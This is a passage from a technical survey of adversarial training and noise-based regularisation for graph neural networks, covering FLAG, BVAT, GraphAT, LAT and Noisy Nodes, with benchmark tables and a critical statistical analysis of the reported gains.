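Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ for the loss and $\delta$ for the change to the features. The condition $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$ means no feature may change by more than $\epsilon$. The inner maximisation searches for the allowed change that increases the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that change.

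Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large non-linear network, but for small changes the loss is nearly linear in the features. The worst case for the linear GNN therefore still serves as a guide: move every feature by a full step $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. Projected gradient ascent, which the literature abbreviates as PGD after its descending version, repeats this step $M$ times:

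$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\Big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta_t),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any entry outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, an entry that starts at 0.004 and has a positive gradient at each step moves to 0.014 and then to 0.02, because 0.024 would exceed $\epsilon$.

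PGD uses only the final perturbation to train the weights. It therefore needs $M$ forward and backward passes to find the perturbation and one more of each to compute the weight gradient. With $M = 8$, PGD takes about nine times as much computation as standard training.

### BVAT, GraphAT and LAT

Three methods from 2019 brought adversarial training to node classification. They build on or resemble virtual adversarial training (VAT), comparing predictions with each other instead of with labels. VAT searches for the perturbation that moves the network's prediction furthest from its prediction on clean features, then trains the network to reduce the gap. It measures the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. Since this requires no labels, VAT can use every node in the graph, whereas an ordinary GCN updates its weights using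 only labelled nodes. *Virtual Adversarial Training on Graph Convolutional Networks in Node Classification* (2019) gives this as its reason for using VAT.

VAT cannot start from a zero perturbation, because the two predictions are then identical and the divergence is at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is zero. It therefore computes the gradient at a tiny random perturbation and rescales the result to the desired length.

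Deng, Dong and Zhu (2019) point out in *Batch Virtual Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* that the perturbation for one node changes the features of many, because a node's prediction depends on its whole neighbourhood. If the perturbations for all nodes are applied at once, they add up wherever neighbourhoods overlap. The total can then exceed the size limit, and it is no longer the worst change for any particular node.

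Their method, BVAT, comes in two versions. The sample-based version picks 100 random nodes whose neighbourhoods do not overlap and computes perturbations only for them. The optimisation-based version adjusts one perturbation of the whole feature matrix over ten gradient steps, with a penalty on its size. Deng and colleagues also trained a GCN with random perturbations, which makes their results unusually informative (test accuracy in percent, ten runs):

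| Training | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Nell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 81.5 | 70.3 | 79.0 | 66.0 |
| Random perturbations | 82.3 ± 2.0 | 71.4 ± 1.9 | 79.2 ± 0.6 | 65.9 ± 1.0 |
| VAT | 82.8 ± 0.8 | 73.0 ± 0.7 | 79.5 ± 0.3 | 66.0 ± 1.1 |
| BVAT, sample-based | 83.4 ± 0.6 | 73.1 ± 1.3 | 79.6 ± 0.5 | 66.0 ± 0.9 |
| BVAT, optimisation-based | 83.6 ± 0.5 | 74.0 ± 0.6 | 79.9 ± 0.4 | 67.1 ± 0.6 |

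Random perturbations account for 0.8 of the 2.1 points gained on Cora, and for less on the other graphs. The adversarial direction seems to matter here, but BVAT's loss also contains a term that rewards confident predictions, so the perturbation may not explain the whole gain. On Cora, the sample-based version made each training epoch 11% longer, and the optimisation-based version made it three times as long.

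GraphAT, by Feng, He and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Adversarial Training*, uses the edges more directly. It perturbs a node so that its prediction moves away from those of its neighbours, and adds the resulting gap to the loss:

$$\beta\sum_i\sum_{j\in N(i)} d\big(f(x_i+r_i),\,f(x_j)\big)$$

Here $r_i$ is the perturbation of node $i$, $d$ measures the difference between two predictions and $\beta$ is the weight of the term. The method needs one extra backward pass to find the perturbations and one extra forward pass to evaluate them. It raised a GCN's accuracy from 69.3% to 73.4% on Citeseer and from 81.4% to 82.5% on Cora. A version combined with VAT reached 73.7% and 82.6%, and its benefit was most consistent for nodes with one or two neighbours.

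The results of Feng and colleagues for VAT alone on Cora differ from those of Deng and colleagues. VAT lowered accuracy by 2.1 points in one set of experiments and raised it by 1.3 points in the other. Both groups used the same graph and the same basic network, so differences of a point or two between methods on Cora may reflect little more than the choice of settings.

Jin and Zhang (2019), in *Latent Adversarial Training of Graph Convolution Networks*, leave the features alone and perturb the output of the first layer. These hidden values are continuous even if the features are not, and they already mix information from features and edges. For a two-layer GCN, their method (LAT) adds this term to the loss, up to a constant factor:

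$$\max_{\zeta}\; \lVert \tilde A\,\zeta\, W^{(2)}\rVert_F^2 \quad\text{with each row of } \zeta \text{ no longer than } \epsilon$$

Here $\tilde A$ is the GCN's averaging matrix, $W^{(2)}$ holds the second layer's weights, and the squared norm is the sum of the squares of all entries. If $\zeta$ were random noise with variance $s^2$, the expected value would be $s^2\lVert\tilde A\rVert_F^2\lVert W^{(2)}\rVert_F^2$, which is the noise penalty of the linear GNN. LAT keeps that penalty's form but replaces the average with a maximum. With LAT, accuracy rose from 70.9% to 72.1% on Citeseer and from 81.4% to 82.3% on Cora, but fell from 79.0% to 78.8% on Pubmed. An epoch on Cora took 0.7 seconds with LAT and 0.3 seconds without it.

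Memory was the main obstacle to using such methods on large graphs. According to Kong and colleagues, a loss with both a clean and an adversarial term needs at least twice as much GPU memory, because backpropagation has to keep the intermediate vectors of both passes. The perturbation also uses memory. Nell, a knowledge graph, has 65,755 nodes with 61,278 features each, almost all of them zero. A perturbation stored in full at four bytes per entry would take about 16 GB. Deng and colleagues had to use sparse perturbations because the full matrix did not fit on their GPU.

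### FLAG step by step

FLAG has no clean term. It trains on perturbed features with the ordinary labels and the ordinary loss, which is why it also works for link and graph prediction. Kong and colleagues always use $M = 3$, and one weight update then goes as follows:

1. Draw a starting perturbation for each feature of each node, uniformly between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$.
2. Add it to the features, run the network, divide the loss by 3 and backpropagate. This single backward pass gives the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the perturbation.
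3. Store the weight gradient without applying it. Move each entry of the perturbation by $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 again with the new perturbation, adding the weight gradient to the stored one.
5. Run the network and backpropagate a third time, and add the last weight gradient.
6. Update the weights once with the total.

Because step 2 divides the loss by 3, the total is the average of the three weight gradients. With learning rate $\tau$, the update is

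$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\tau}{M}\sum_{t=0}^{M-1}\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_t),\,y\big)$$

For example, the perturbation to one feature of one node might start at 0.004, with a step size of $\alpha = 0.01$ and $M = 3$. If both gradients are positive, the perturbation moves to 0.014 and then to 0.024, and all three values contribute to the weight update. If the second gradient is negative, the perturbation moves to 0.014 and back to 0.004. The largest possible magnitude is 0.03, which requires starting at 0.01 and taking two steps outwards. In general, the maximum magnitude is $M\alpha$.

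This reach is the only limit on the perturbation's size, because FLAG omits the projection. Kong and colleagues say they omit it because earlier work had found that large perturbations help generalisation, and because removing $\epsilon$ leaves one fewer setting to tune.

With $M = 1$, the procedure never takes a gradient step and only adds uniform noise with a standard deviation of $\alpha/\sqrt3$, or about 0.006 in the example. Comparing $M = 1$ with $M = 3$ would be the natural way to test what the adversarial steps contribute, but Kong and colleagues' result tables have no row for random noise.

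FLAG takes the averaged update from Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), who used it in *FreeLB* to fine-tune language models with perturbed word embeddings. They note that it amounts to training on a batch $M$ times as large, in which each example appears with $M$ different perturbations. Because the passes run one after another, the memory for the network's intermediate vectors does not grow with $M$. Unlike FLAG, FreeLB keeps the projection and divides the gradient by its norm instead of taking its sign.

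Zhu and colleagues also recommend using the same dropout mask in every pass. Otherwise, each step adjusts the perturbation to raise the loss of one network, and the next pass applies it to a slightly different one. The published FLAG code, however, calls the network again in training mode for each pass, so a standard dropout layer draws a new mask each time.

#### Unlabelled nodes, categories and links

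In node classification, FLAG can take larger steps for unlabelled nodes than for labelled ones. Kong and colleagues argue that a distant neighbour should have less influence on a prediction, so its features can tolerate a larger change. They doubled the step for unlabelled nodes on ogbn-products and for one network on ogbn-arxiv, and kept the steps equal in their other experiments. The larger steps helped more on ogbn-products, where 8% of nodes have training labels, than on ogbn-arxiv, where 54% do. An unlabelled node gets its gradient only from labelled nodes within reach. If there are none, the gradient is zero and the node keeps its random starting perturbation.

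For molecules, FLAG perturbs the embeddings of the atom categories. A fixed step size has the same weakness there as random noise of fixed size. In link prediction, FLAG also draws a new set of false edges for each pass.

The step size needs tuning. Published values range from 0.0001 on ogbn-mag, a graph of papers, authors and institutions, to 0.02 on ogbn-products for a network without message passing. They also depend on the architecture. When Kong and colleagues added a virtual node, an artificial node connected to every other node, they reduced the step size on ogbg-molhiv from 0.005 to 0.001 for one network and from 0.01 to 0.001 for another.

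### Gains and losses on the OGB datasets

Kong and colleagues added FLAG to existing networks without changing their architecture or training set-up. Besides GCN, the networks include GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour; GraphSAGE, which treats a node's own vector separately from its neighbours'; GIN, which sums the neighbours' vectors; and DeeperGCN, a design for networks with many layers. Most of the baseline scores come from the public OGB leaderboard.

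To see which differences stand out from the variation between runs, divide each by its standard error. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations without and with FLAG and each score is the mean of ten runs, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{10}}$$

For GAT on ogbn-products, the standard deviations are 0.59 and 0.45, so the gain of 2.31 points has a standard error of 0.235. The gain is 9.8 times its standard error, and random variation seldom produces a ratio beyond about 2 in either direction.

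| Dataset and metric | Network | Without FLAG | With FLAG | Difference ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-products, accuracy | GAT | 79.45 | 81.76 | 9.8 |
| ogbn-arxiv, accuracy | GraphSAGE | 71.49 | 72.19 | 6.5 |
| ogbn-arxiv, accuracy | GAT | 73.65 | 73.71 | 1.1 |
| ogbn-proteins, ROC-AUC | GCN | 72.51 | 71.71 | −4.1 |
| ogbn-proteins, ROC-AUC | GraphSAGE | 77.68 | 76.57 | −4.5 |
| ogbl-ddi, Hits@20 | GCN | 37.07 | 51.41 | 7.2 |
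| ogbl-collab, Hits@50 | GraphSAGE | 48.10 | 48.44 | 1.2 |
| ogbg-molhiv, ROC-AUC | GIN | 75.58 | 76.54 | 1.7 |
| ogbg-molhiv, ROC-AUC | GCN with virtual node | 75.99 | 75.45 | −0.9 |
| ogbg-molpcba, average precision | GIN with virtual node | 27.03 | 28.34 | 9.3 |

The main results cover 34 combinations of network and dataset. FLAG raised the score in 30, in 21 of them by more than two standard errors. It lowered the score in four, but only the two losses on ogbn-proteins exceed two standard errors. The standard-error calculation assumes that the leaderboard baselines, like FLAG, were run ten times. It does not account for Kong and colleagues tuning the step size for each network while leaving the baselines unchanged.

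On ogbg-molhiv, FLAG changed none of the five networks' scores by as much as two standard errors, because scores on this dataset vary by a point or more between runs. This variation also weakens Kong and colleagues' remark that FLAG exaggerates the harm where a virtual node has already hurt a GCN. The virtual node lowered the GCN's score by 0.07 points and FLAG lowered it by another 0.54, but neither difference means much with standard deviations above 1.

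The losses on ogbn-proteins are real and are probably related to the substitute features. GCN and GraphSAGE used the average of the features on each protein's edges, whereas DeeperGCN used their sum and gained 0.16 points. A protein in this graph has about 600 edges on average, so the sums are roughly 600 times as large as the averages, but the step size for DeeperGCN was only eight times as large. Its perturbation was thus about 75 times smaller relative to the features, which may be why it did no harm. Scale cannot fully explain the difference, however, because when Kong and colleagues gave DeeperGCN the averaged features, even large perturbations left its results unchanged.

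FLAG mostly combines well with other regularisers. On ogbn-products, GAT reaches 75.67% accuracy without dropout, 79.45% with dropout, and 81.76% with both dropout and FLAG. FLAG's effect depends more on how a large graph is split into training batches. For GraphSAGE on the same dataset, FLAG added 0.66 points with neighbour sampling, which uses a random subset of each node's neighbours, and 0.52 points with GraphSAINT, which samples subgraphs. With Cluster-GCN, which divides the graph into tightly connected groups, FLAG lowered accuracy from 78.97% to 78.60%, a drop of 2.7 standard errors that Kong and colleagues do not explain.

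### FLAG against PGD and "free" training

The "free" in FLAG's name comes from *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), which also computes the weight and perturbation gradients in one backward pass. "Free" training updates the weights after every pass and trains on the same batch $M$ times in a row. As *Fast is better than free* (2020) explains, it divides the number of epochs by $M$ to keep total computation at the level of ordinary training.

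One drawback is that the perturbation is always slightly out of date, because each step raises the loss for weights that have changed by the next pass. Clean accuracy also falls as the number of repeats increases, from 91.45% with two repeats to 83.94% with ten on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

The three methods differ in which perturbations they use and when they update the weights. Suppose that all three start from 0.004 with a step size of 0.01, that every gradient is positive and that no projection intervenes:

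| Method with $M = 3$ | Passes per batch | Perturbations the weights learn from | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4 | 0.034 | 1 |
| "Free" training | 3 | 0.004, 0.014, 0.024 | 3 |
| FLAG | 3 | 0.004, 0.014, 0.024 | 1 |

Kong and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets, with eight steps for PGD and "free" training and three for FLAG:

| Training | ogbn-products, GAT | ogbl-ddi, GraphSAGE | ogbg-molhiv, GIN |
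|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.45 ± 0.59 | 53.90 ± 4.74 | 75.58 ± 1.40 |
| PGD | 80.96 ± 0.41 | 62.02 ± 6.56 | 76.14 ± 1.62 |
| "Free" | 79.42 ± 0.84 | 58.61 ± 6.0 | 74.93 ± 1.29 |
| FLAG | 81.76 ± 0.45 | 63.31 ± 6.06 | 76.54 ± 1.14 |
| FLAG, fewer epochs | 80.64 ± 0.74 | – | – |

They credit FLAG's lead to the variety of its perturbations. On ogbn-arxiv, they measured how far each method moved the features and found that PGD's perturbations cluster around one size while FLAG's spread over a wide range. But the lead over PGD is clear only on ogbn-products, where it is 4.2 standard errors, compared with about half a standard error on the other two datasets. PGD also took more steps, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of variety from the effect of smaller perturbations. FLAG's practical advantage is better supported, because it does at least as well as PGD with a third of the passes.

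FLAG still needs about three times as much computation per update as ordinary training, so part of its gain might come from the extra computation. To check this, Kong and colleagues cut the number of epochs until GAT with FLAG took 91 minutes on ogbn-products, against 88 minutes for 100 ordinary epochs. Accuracy was 80.64%, which is 1.19 points, or 4.0 standard errors, above the baseline. About half of the gain therefore remains when training times are nearly equal.

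### Are discrete features the reason?

Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on clean images but improve performance on text. Zhu and colleagues cite losses in clean accuracy of up to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. In their own experiments on text, FreeLB raised a small language model's average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. Kong and colleagues conjecture that the difference comes from the data rather than the architecture, and that adversarial noise helps when the inputs are discrete.

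The idea has some intuitive appeal. A paper either contains a word or does not, so changing a word's entry from 0 to 0.01 still clearly means the word is absent, and no real paper with a different label has those feature values. Pixel values vary continuously, and small differences between them can carry useful information that adversarial training teaches the network to ignore.

Kong and colleagues applied FLAG to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that uses each node's features and ignores the edges. Its accuracy rose from 61.06% to 62.41% on ogbn-products and from 55.50% to 56.02% on ogbn-arxiv, although MLPs lose accuracy under adversarial training on images. They also cite an earlier finding that adversarial training can help on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white. In another experiment, they added Gaussian noise to Cora's binary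 features to make them continuous, and trained a GCN with and without single-step adversarial perturbations. The perturbations improved accuracy when there was no noise, but began to reduce it as the noise increased.

The MLP result shows that the benefit does not depend on message passing. It is weaker evidence about discreteness, because neither dataset has discrete features. The features of ogbn-arxiv are averages of word embeddings, and those of ogbn-products, which Kong and colleagues describe as binary, have been compressed into continuous values. If these features still counted as discrete because the underlying words are discrete and averaging or compression leaves the possible inputs at separate points, then almost any digital data would count as discrete, including photographs, and the conjecture would need a precise measure of how far apart the points have to be.

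The Cora experiment tests the idea more directly, but the added noise both makes the features continuous and hides some of the information about which words a paper contains. A network trained on noisy features may benefit less from further perturbation. A cleaner test would replace each 0 with a random value between 0 and 0.4 and each 1 with a random value between 0.6 and 1. This would make the features continuous while preserving the information about which words each paper contains.

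Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical justification for the conjecture. A shortage of labels could explain several of their results equally well. Both the MLP and GAT gained more on ogbn-products than on ogbn-arxiv, and in ogbn-products few nodes have labels and the test products differ systematically from the training products. However, the two datasets differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible alternative.

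### Perturbing weights and hidden vectors

LAT had already moved the perturbation from the features to the first hidden layer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, take this further with PerturbEmbedding, which can perturb the hidden vectors of any layer. They argue that perturbing features, edges or weights is a special case of this. For features, the argument takes one line:

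$$A(X+\Delta_X)W = AXW + A\Delta_X W$$

where $A$ holds the edges and $\Delta_X$ is the change to the features $X$. The result is the original hidden layer plus $A\Delta_X W$, so perturbing the hidden layer by that amount has the same effect.

This is correct for any single perturbation, but the methods are not interchangeable. $A$ averages random noise added to the features but not independent noise added to the hidden layer. The most harmful change within a given size limit also differs between the features and the hidden layer.

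Yang and colleagues tested random and adversarial perturbations of features, edges, weights and hidden vectors. They trained a second network, a generator, to produce adversarial perturbations that raise the loss, whereas FLAG uses gradient steps. They used seven datasets and three networks, GCN, GAT and LINKX, and ran each setting five times. LINKX processes features and edges separately and does no message passing. For GCN and GAT, they perturbed only the output of the first layer, as in LAT.

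Perturbing hidden vectors gave the best average in 34 of 42 comparisons with the other three places, though often by a small margin. On Pubmed, for example, GAT scored 87.57% with random noise on its hidden vectors and 87.54% with random noise on its features.

Random noise scored higher than adversarial noise in 11 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset when added to hidden vectors, and in 14 of 21 when added to features. The adversarial version won by a wide margin in one case, GCN on Squirrel, a graph of Wikipedia pages, where it reached 56.52% on hidden vectors against 51.12% for random noise and 50.72% for the plain network. The other differences are mostly within the variation between runs. These results concern a trained generator, so they do not prove that FLAG's gradient steps are unnecessary, but they make the missing $M = 1$ row in FLAG's own results a more serious omission.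 They also contrast with BVAT, where the adversarial direction beat random noise on all four graphs. Deng and colleagues had labels for at most 5% of the nodes, while Yang and colleagues trained on about half of them.

Yang and colleagues also ran FLAG itself on a GCN (test accuracy in percent):

| Dataset | Plain GCN | FLAG | PerturbEmbedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 64.56 ± 2.85 | 66.49 ± 2.48 | 68.51 ± 1.15 |
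| Squirrel | 50.72 ± 0.69 | 50.10 ± 1.02 | 56.52 ± 1.46 |
| Film | 29.14 ± 0.62 | 29.23 ± 0.84 | 30.25 ± 1.48 |
| Cora | 87.28 ± 1.26 | 87.48 ± 0.95 | 88.13 ± 0.79 |
| Citeseer | 76.68 ± 1.64 | 75.48 ± 1.31 | 78.63 ± 1.27 |
| Pubmed | 87.38 ± 0.66 | 87.88 ± 0.53 | 87.99 ± 0.33 |
| Penn94 | 82.10 ± 0.34 | Out of memory | 82.98 ± 0.21 |

The comparison favours PerturbEmbedding because its entry on every dataset is the higher of its random and adversarial test scores, while FLAG has only one score. With five runs each, PerturbEmbedding leads FLAG by more than two standard errors only on Squirrel and Citeseer.

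Discrete features do not seem to be enough for FLAG to help. Cora and Citeseer have binary word features, yet FLAG changed accuracy on them by only +0.2 and −1.2 points, both within about one standard error. FLAG's failure on Penn94, a Facebook friendship network with 41,554 nodes, qualifies the claim that it uses little memory. It avoids storing several copies of the GNN's intermediate vectors, but it still needs a full perturbation of the feature matrix and a gradient of the same size.

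GraphAT also has a limitation on some of these graphs, because its loss pulls neighbouring predictions together. Only 22% of the edges in Squirrel connect pages of the same class, so such a loss is bound to reduce accuracy there. In the same experiments, a method that Yang and colleagues label VAT, which appears to be GraphAT, reduced accuracy on Squirrel from 50.72% to 27.91%.

### FLAG in Graphormer

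FLAG soon became standard in competitive molecular models. *Do Transformers Really Perform Bad for Graph Representation?* (2021) introduced Graphormer, in which every atom exchanges information with every other atom, not only with its neighbours. Its developers trained it on the 3.8 million molecules of PCQM4M and then fine-tuned it on smaller datasets. They used FLAG during fine-tuning because a model with tens of millions of weights easily overfits a small dataset.

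With FLAG, Graphormer reached an average precision of 31.39% on ogbg-molpcba, against 28.42% for DeeperGCN with FLAG, and a ROC-AUC of 80.51% on ogbg-molhiv. There was no Graphormer run without FLAG, so these scores don't show how much FLAG contributed. The ogbg-molhiv score is also less impressive than it looks, since a random forest, a much simpler model, reached 80.60% using standard chemical fingerprints.

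On ogbg-molpcba, Graphormer's developers restored the projection, with a maximum perturbation of 0.001 and a step size of 0.001. No perturbation can then be larger than a single step, so most of the variety in size that Kong and colleagues valued is lost. Graphormer's results on this dataset hardly depended on the FLAG settings, although the search covered values of $M$ from 1 to 4. If $M = 1$ means the same as in the original code, plain uniform noise did about as well on this dataset as several adversarial steps.

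On ogbg-molhiv, by contrast, the settings strongly affected the results. The developers searched over four values each for $M$, the step size and the maximum perturbation, up to 64 combinations in all, and reported the best, which used $M = 2$ and a maximum perturbation of 0. The zero presumably switches the projection off. With 41,127 molecules, ogbg-molhiv is about a tenth the size of ogbg-molpcba, and its scores vary more between runs, so the best score from such a wide search can be partly due to luck.

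*Automated Data Augmentations for Graph Classification* (2022) later compared FLAG, DropEdge and several other methods with GraphAug, which learns its augmentations from the data. GraphAug scored highest on all seven datasets, including ogbg-molhiv, though its developers ran the comparison.

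## Noisy Nodes: corrupting the input and training the network to undo it

With plain random noise or FLAG, the original label is the only training signal. Noisy Nodes, the method of Godwin and colleagues, adds a second signal by training the network to undo the noise at every node. On 3D molecules this lowers error by up to about a quarter, and adding noise without the denoising loss gives almost none of that improvement. On graphs without 3D positions the gains are 2% or less. Godwin and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to reduced oversmoothing, but their results only partly support this.

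### The training step

One training step works as follows:

1. Draw noise for every node and add it to the node's features. If the edges depend on atom positions, recompute them from the noisy positions.
2. Run the network on the corrupted graph. One output head pools the node vectors and predicts the main target, such as an energy. A second head takes each node's final vector and predicts a correction for that node.
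3. Compare the main prediction with the original label, and each node's correction with its own target.
4. Add the two losses and update the weights.

$$L = L_{\text{main}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{denoise}}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the denoising loss. Setting it to zero leaves plain input noise, which makes that the natural control.

The target for the second head depends on whether the dataset records where each atom ends up after the structure relaxes, meaning that the atoms move until the forces on them are close to zero. If so, the target is the displacement from the atom's noisy starting position to its relaxed position. For example, if an atom starts at 1.00 along some axis and relaxes to 1.30, noise that shifts its start to 1.05 lowers the target from 0.30 to 0.25.

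Other datasets contain only relaxed structures. The clean input is then the target, so if noise moves an atom from 1.00 to 1.05, its target displacement is −0.05.

For molecular graphs with atom and bond types but no positions, Godwin and colleagues flip each category to a random alternative with 5% probability. The second head predicts the original category, and the denoising loss is cross-entropy. In a molecule of 14 atoms with nine descriptors each, this changes about six of the 126 atom descriptors.

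### Why undoing the noise might help

Suppose that every molecule in a dataset is a pair of atoms exactly 1.0 apart, and that noise moves each atom independently along the line between them. In one training example, the atoms end up 1.1 apart. The input doesn't show how far each atom moved, so the correction that minimises the expected denoising loss is to move each atom 0.05 toward the other. Over many examples, this removes half of the noise variance. The other half comes from shifts that both atoms share, which leave the distance unchanged.

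To make this correction, the network has to give the two atoms different outputs. If the outputs were identical, the best possible correction would be zero for both atoms, which removes no noise. The network also has to learn that the normal distance is 1.0.

These two requirements correspond to Godwin and colleagues' two main explanations, the first of which concerns oversmoothing. Many deep GNNs have residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input, so a layer can leave the node vectors unchanged by outputting zero. Such networks can therefore avoid oversmoothing, and Godwin and colleagues treat it as a training problem. They want a loss that penalises identical node vectors and makes the differences between them meaningful. Giving each node its own denoising target should do both.

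The second explanation is that, to map noisy structures to clean ones, a network has to learn which atom arrangements occur in real molecules. Such arrangements are a tiny fraction of those possible, because bond lengths and angles vary little and the same groups of atoms recur. Denoising autoencoders, an older kind of network that reconstructs clean inputs from corrupted ones, use the same idea. Godwin and colleagues speculate that the recurring structures also help with the main prediction.

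For molecules, they add a physical argument. An equilibrium structure places the atoms at a local energy minimum, so almost any random displacement raises the energy. A network trained to undo the displacement therefore learns to map high-energy arrangements to low-energy ones, which for small noise is closely related to learning the forces on the atoms.

### Measurements of node diversity

To test the oversmoothing explanation, Godwin and colleagues plotted the mean average distance (MAD) at each layer of a 16-layer network. The layers' updates stayed diverse throughout the network with Noisy Nodes but became more alike without it. Randomly dropping edges or nodes preserved less diversity than Noisy Nodes did. The paper's text lists the training data for this plot as QM9, a set of small molecules with 3D positions, while the caption lists ogbg-molpcba. The caption is probably right, because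 the network in the plot is the type they used on ogbg-molpcba, and separate plots cover a different network on QM9.

The measurements are weak evidence that diversity causes the improvement. The denoising loss rewards distinct vectors directly, so diversity should rise whether or not it helps the main prediction. One of the QM9 plots also sorts the layers by MAD, which would make any set of values look like a steady decline, although Godwin and colleagues report the same trend without sorting.

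Noise can also keep node vectors apart without any denoising loss. Chehreghani (2026), in *Persistent Gaussian Perturbations Prevent Oversmoothing in Recurrent Graph Neural Networks*, analyses a GNN that applies the same update $F$ again and again and adds fresh Gaussian noise after every step:

$$H^{(t+1)} = F(H^{(t)}) + \sigma\,\Xi^{(t)}$$

Here $H^{(t)}$ holds all the node vectors after $t$ steps, $\sigma$ is the noise scale and $\Xi^{(t)}$ contains independent standard Gaussian numbers. However strongly $F$ smooths the vectors, the newest noise has not yet passed through it. A follow-up by Chehreghani (2026), *Finite-Time Node Separation in Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Persistent Gaussian Perturbations*, turns this into an exact formula for any two nodes $i$ and $j$:

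$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_i^{(t+1)}-h_j^{(t+1)}\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert F_i(H^{(t)})-F_j(H^{(t)})\rVert^2 + 2\sigma^2 d$$

where $d$ is the length of each vector. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $d = 16$, the noise contributes 0.32. In simulations of untrained networks on three 30-node graphs, the measured contribution averaged between 0.319 and 0.320.

Averaging the formula over all edges shows that the Dirichlet energy per edge is at least $2\sigma^2 d$ after every step. The earlier paper instead states a lower bound containing the factor $1/(1-\alpha^2)$, where $\alpha < 1$ limits how much of the difference between node vectors survives an update. The proof of that bound reverses an inequality, so the factor belongs to an upper bound. An update that sets every vector to zero is a counterexample, since it satisfies the assumptions for any $\alpha$ but leaves only the latest noise. The lower bound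 without the factor holds, but it never exceeds $2\sigma^2 d$.

Unlike Noisy Nodes, this mechanism adds noise to the hidden vectors at every step, without a loss that trains the network to remove it, and the resulting differences between nodes are random. The $2\sigma^2 d$ would be there even if the network had discarded all its input. Neither paper measures prediction accuracy, and Chehreghani leaves the connection between Dirichlet energy and accuracy as an open question.

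### QM9: noise alone against noise with denoising

The most informative experiment on Noisy Nodes includes a control with noise but no denoising loss. It uses QM9, a dataset of 134,000 molecules at equilibrium, each with up to nine heavy atoms, and twelve properties to predict. Godwin and colleagues used the Graph Network Simulator (GNS), which Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues had built to simulate water and sand. They added noise to the atom positions with a standard deviation of 0.02 ångström, about 2% of the length of a carbon–hydrogen bond.

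They divide the mean absolute error for each property by the property's standard deviation and average the results over the twelve properties. They also average the logarithms of these errors, which stops the hardest properties from dominating:

| Training | Layers | Standardised error (%) | Mean log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 10 | 1.17 | −5.39 |
| Noise, no denoising loss | 10 | 1.16 | −5.32 |
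| Noisy Nodes | 10 | 0.90 | −5.58 |
| Noisy Nodes, some layers sharing weights | 30 | 0.88 | −5.60 |

Noise alone lowers the standardised error by only 0.01 and worsens the logarithmic score by the equivalent of a 7% higher error on a typical property. Adding the denoising loss lowers the standardised error by 23% and the typical error by 17%. This is strong evidence that the benefit on QM9 comes from the extra training target. The ablation has only one row with noise alone, so it does not rule out a benefit at another noise scale.

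Nearly all of the improvement is present at ten layers, and increasing the depth to 30 reduces the error only from 0.90 to 0.88.

Noisy Nodes made predictions of one property, the electronic spatial extent, much worse. This property measures how far a molecule's electrons spread out from its centre. The network's error on it rose from 0.33 squared bohr radii without noise to 0.70 with Noisy Nodes. Godwin and colleagues suggest that this property is unusually sensitive to noise and needs a much smaller noise scale.

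A rough calculation supports them. If each electron sat on its atom, it would contribute its squared distance from the centre. Moving a carbon atom, which has six electrons, from 2.00 to 2.02 ångström from the centre would then change the total by 6 × (2.02² − 2.00²) = 0.48 square ångström, or about 1.7 squared bohr radii. A typical displacement of a single atom therefore shifts the true value by several times the network's error, while the training label stays the same. The total energy is less sensitive because the forces are close to zero at equilibrium, so a small displacement has almost no first-order effect.

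### OC20: separating the node target from the noise

The Open Catalyst 2020 dataset (OC20) describes small molecules, called adsorbates, on the surfaces of catalysts. The main task is to predict the energy of the relaxed structure from the initial structure. The dataset also gives the relaxed positions, so a network can learn to predict each atom's displacement without added noise. Researchers can therefore test this node target separately from the noise.

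Here, Godwin and colleagues first place the atoms at a random point between their initial and relaxed positions, then add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 ångström. In the example above, an atom halfway along its path is at 1.15. If noise moves it to 1.20, its target displacement is 0.10.

The network performed poorly when trained on energies alone, and adding layers did not help. Adding the position target without noise lowered the error, and deeper networks then did better. Adding noise lowered the error much further, and even a three-layer network then beat the best earlier results on the validation set. The extra weights in deep networks do not explain the gains. A 50-layer network that used the same weights in every layer had an average validation error of 0.51 eV with Noisy Nodes, compared with 0.58 eV for an ordinary 50-layer network without Noisy Nodes.

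Godwin and colleagues attribute the failure of deeper networks without a node target to oversmoothing, but their training curves suggest overfitting. The training loss kept falling while validation performance got worse. If the node vectors had become too similar to carry useful information, the network should also have struggled to fit the training data. The three-layer network's success is hard to attribute to oversmoothing too, since oversmoothing builds up over many layers.

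*Equiformer* (2022) provides a later comparison with a more specialised network, whose internal vectors rotate along with the molecule. The validation errors, in eV, are:

| Training | Blocks | Epochs | Familiar systems | New adsorbates | New catalysts | Both new | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy only | 6 | 20 | 0.509 | 0.627 | 0.505 | 0.555 | 0.549 |
| With position target | 18 | 20 | 0.422 | 0.542 | 0.423 | 0.475 | 0.466 |
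| With position target and noise | 18 | 40 | 0.416 | 0.498 | 0.417 | 0.434 | 0.441 |

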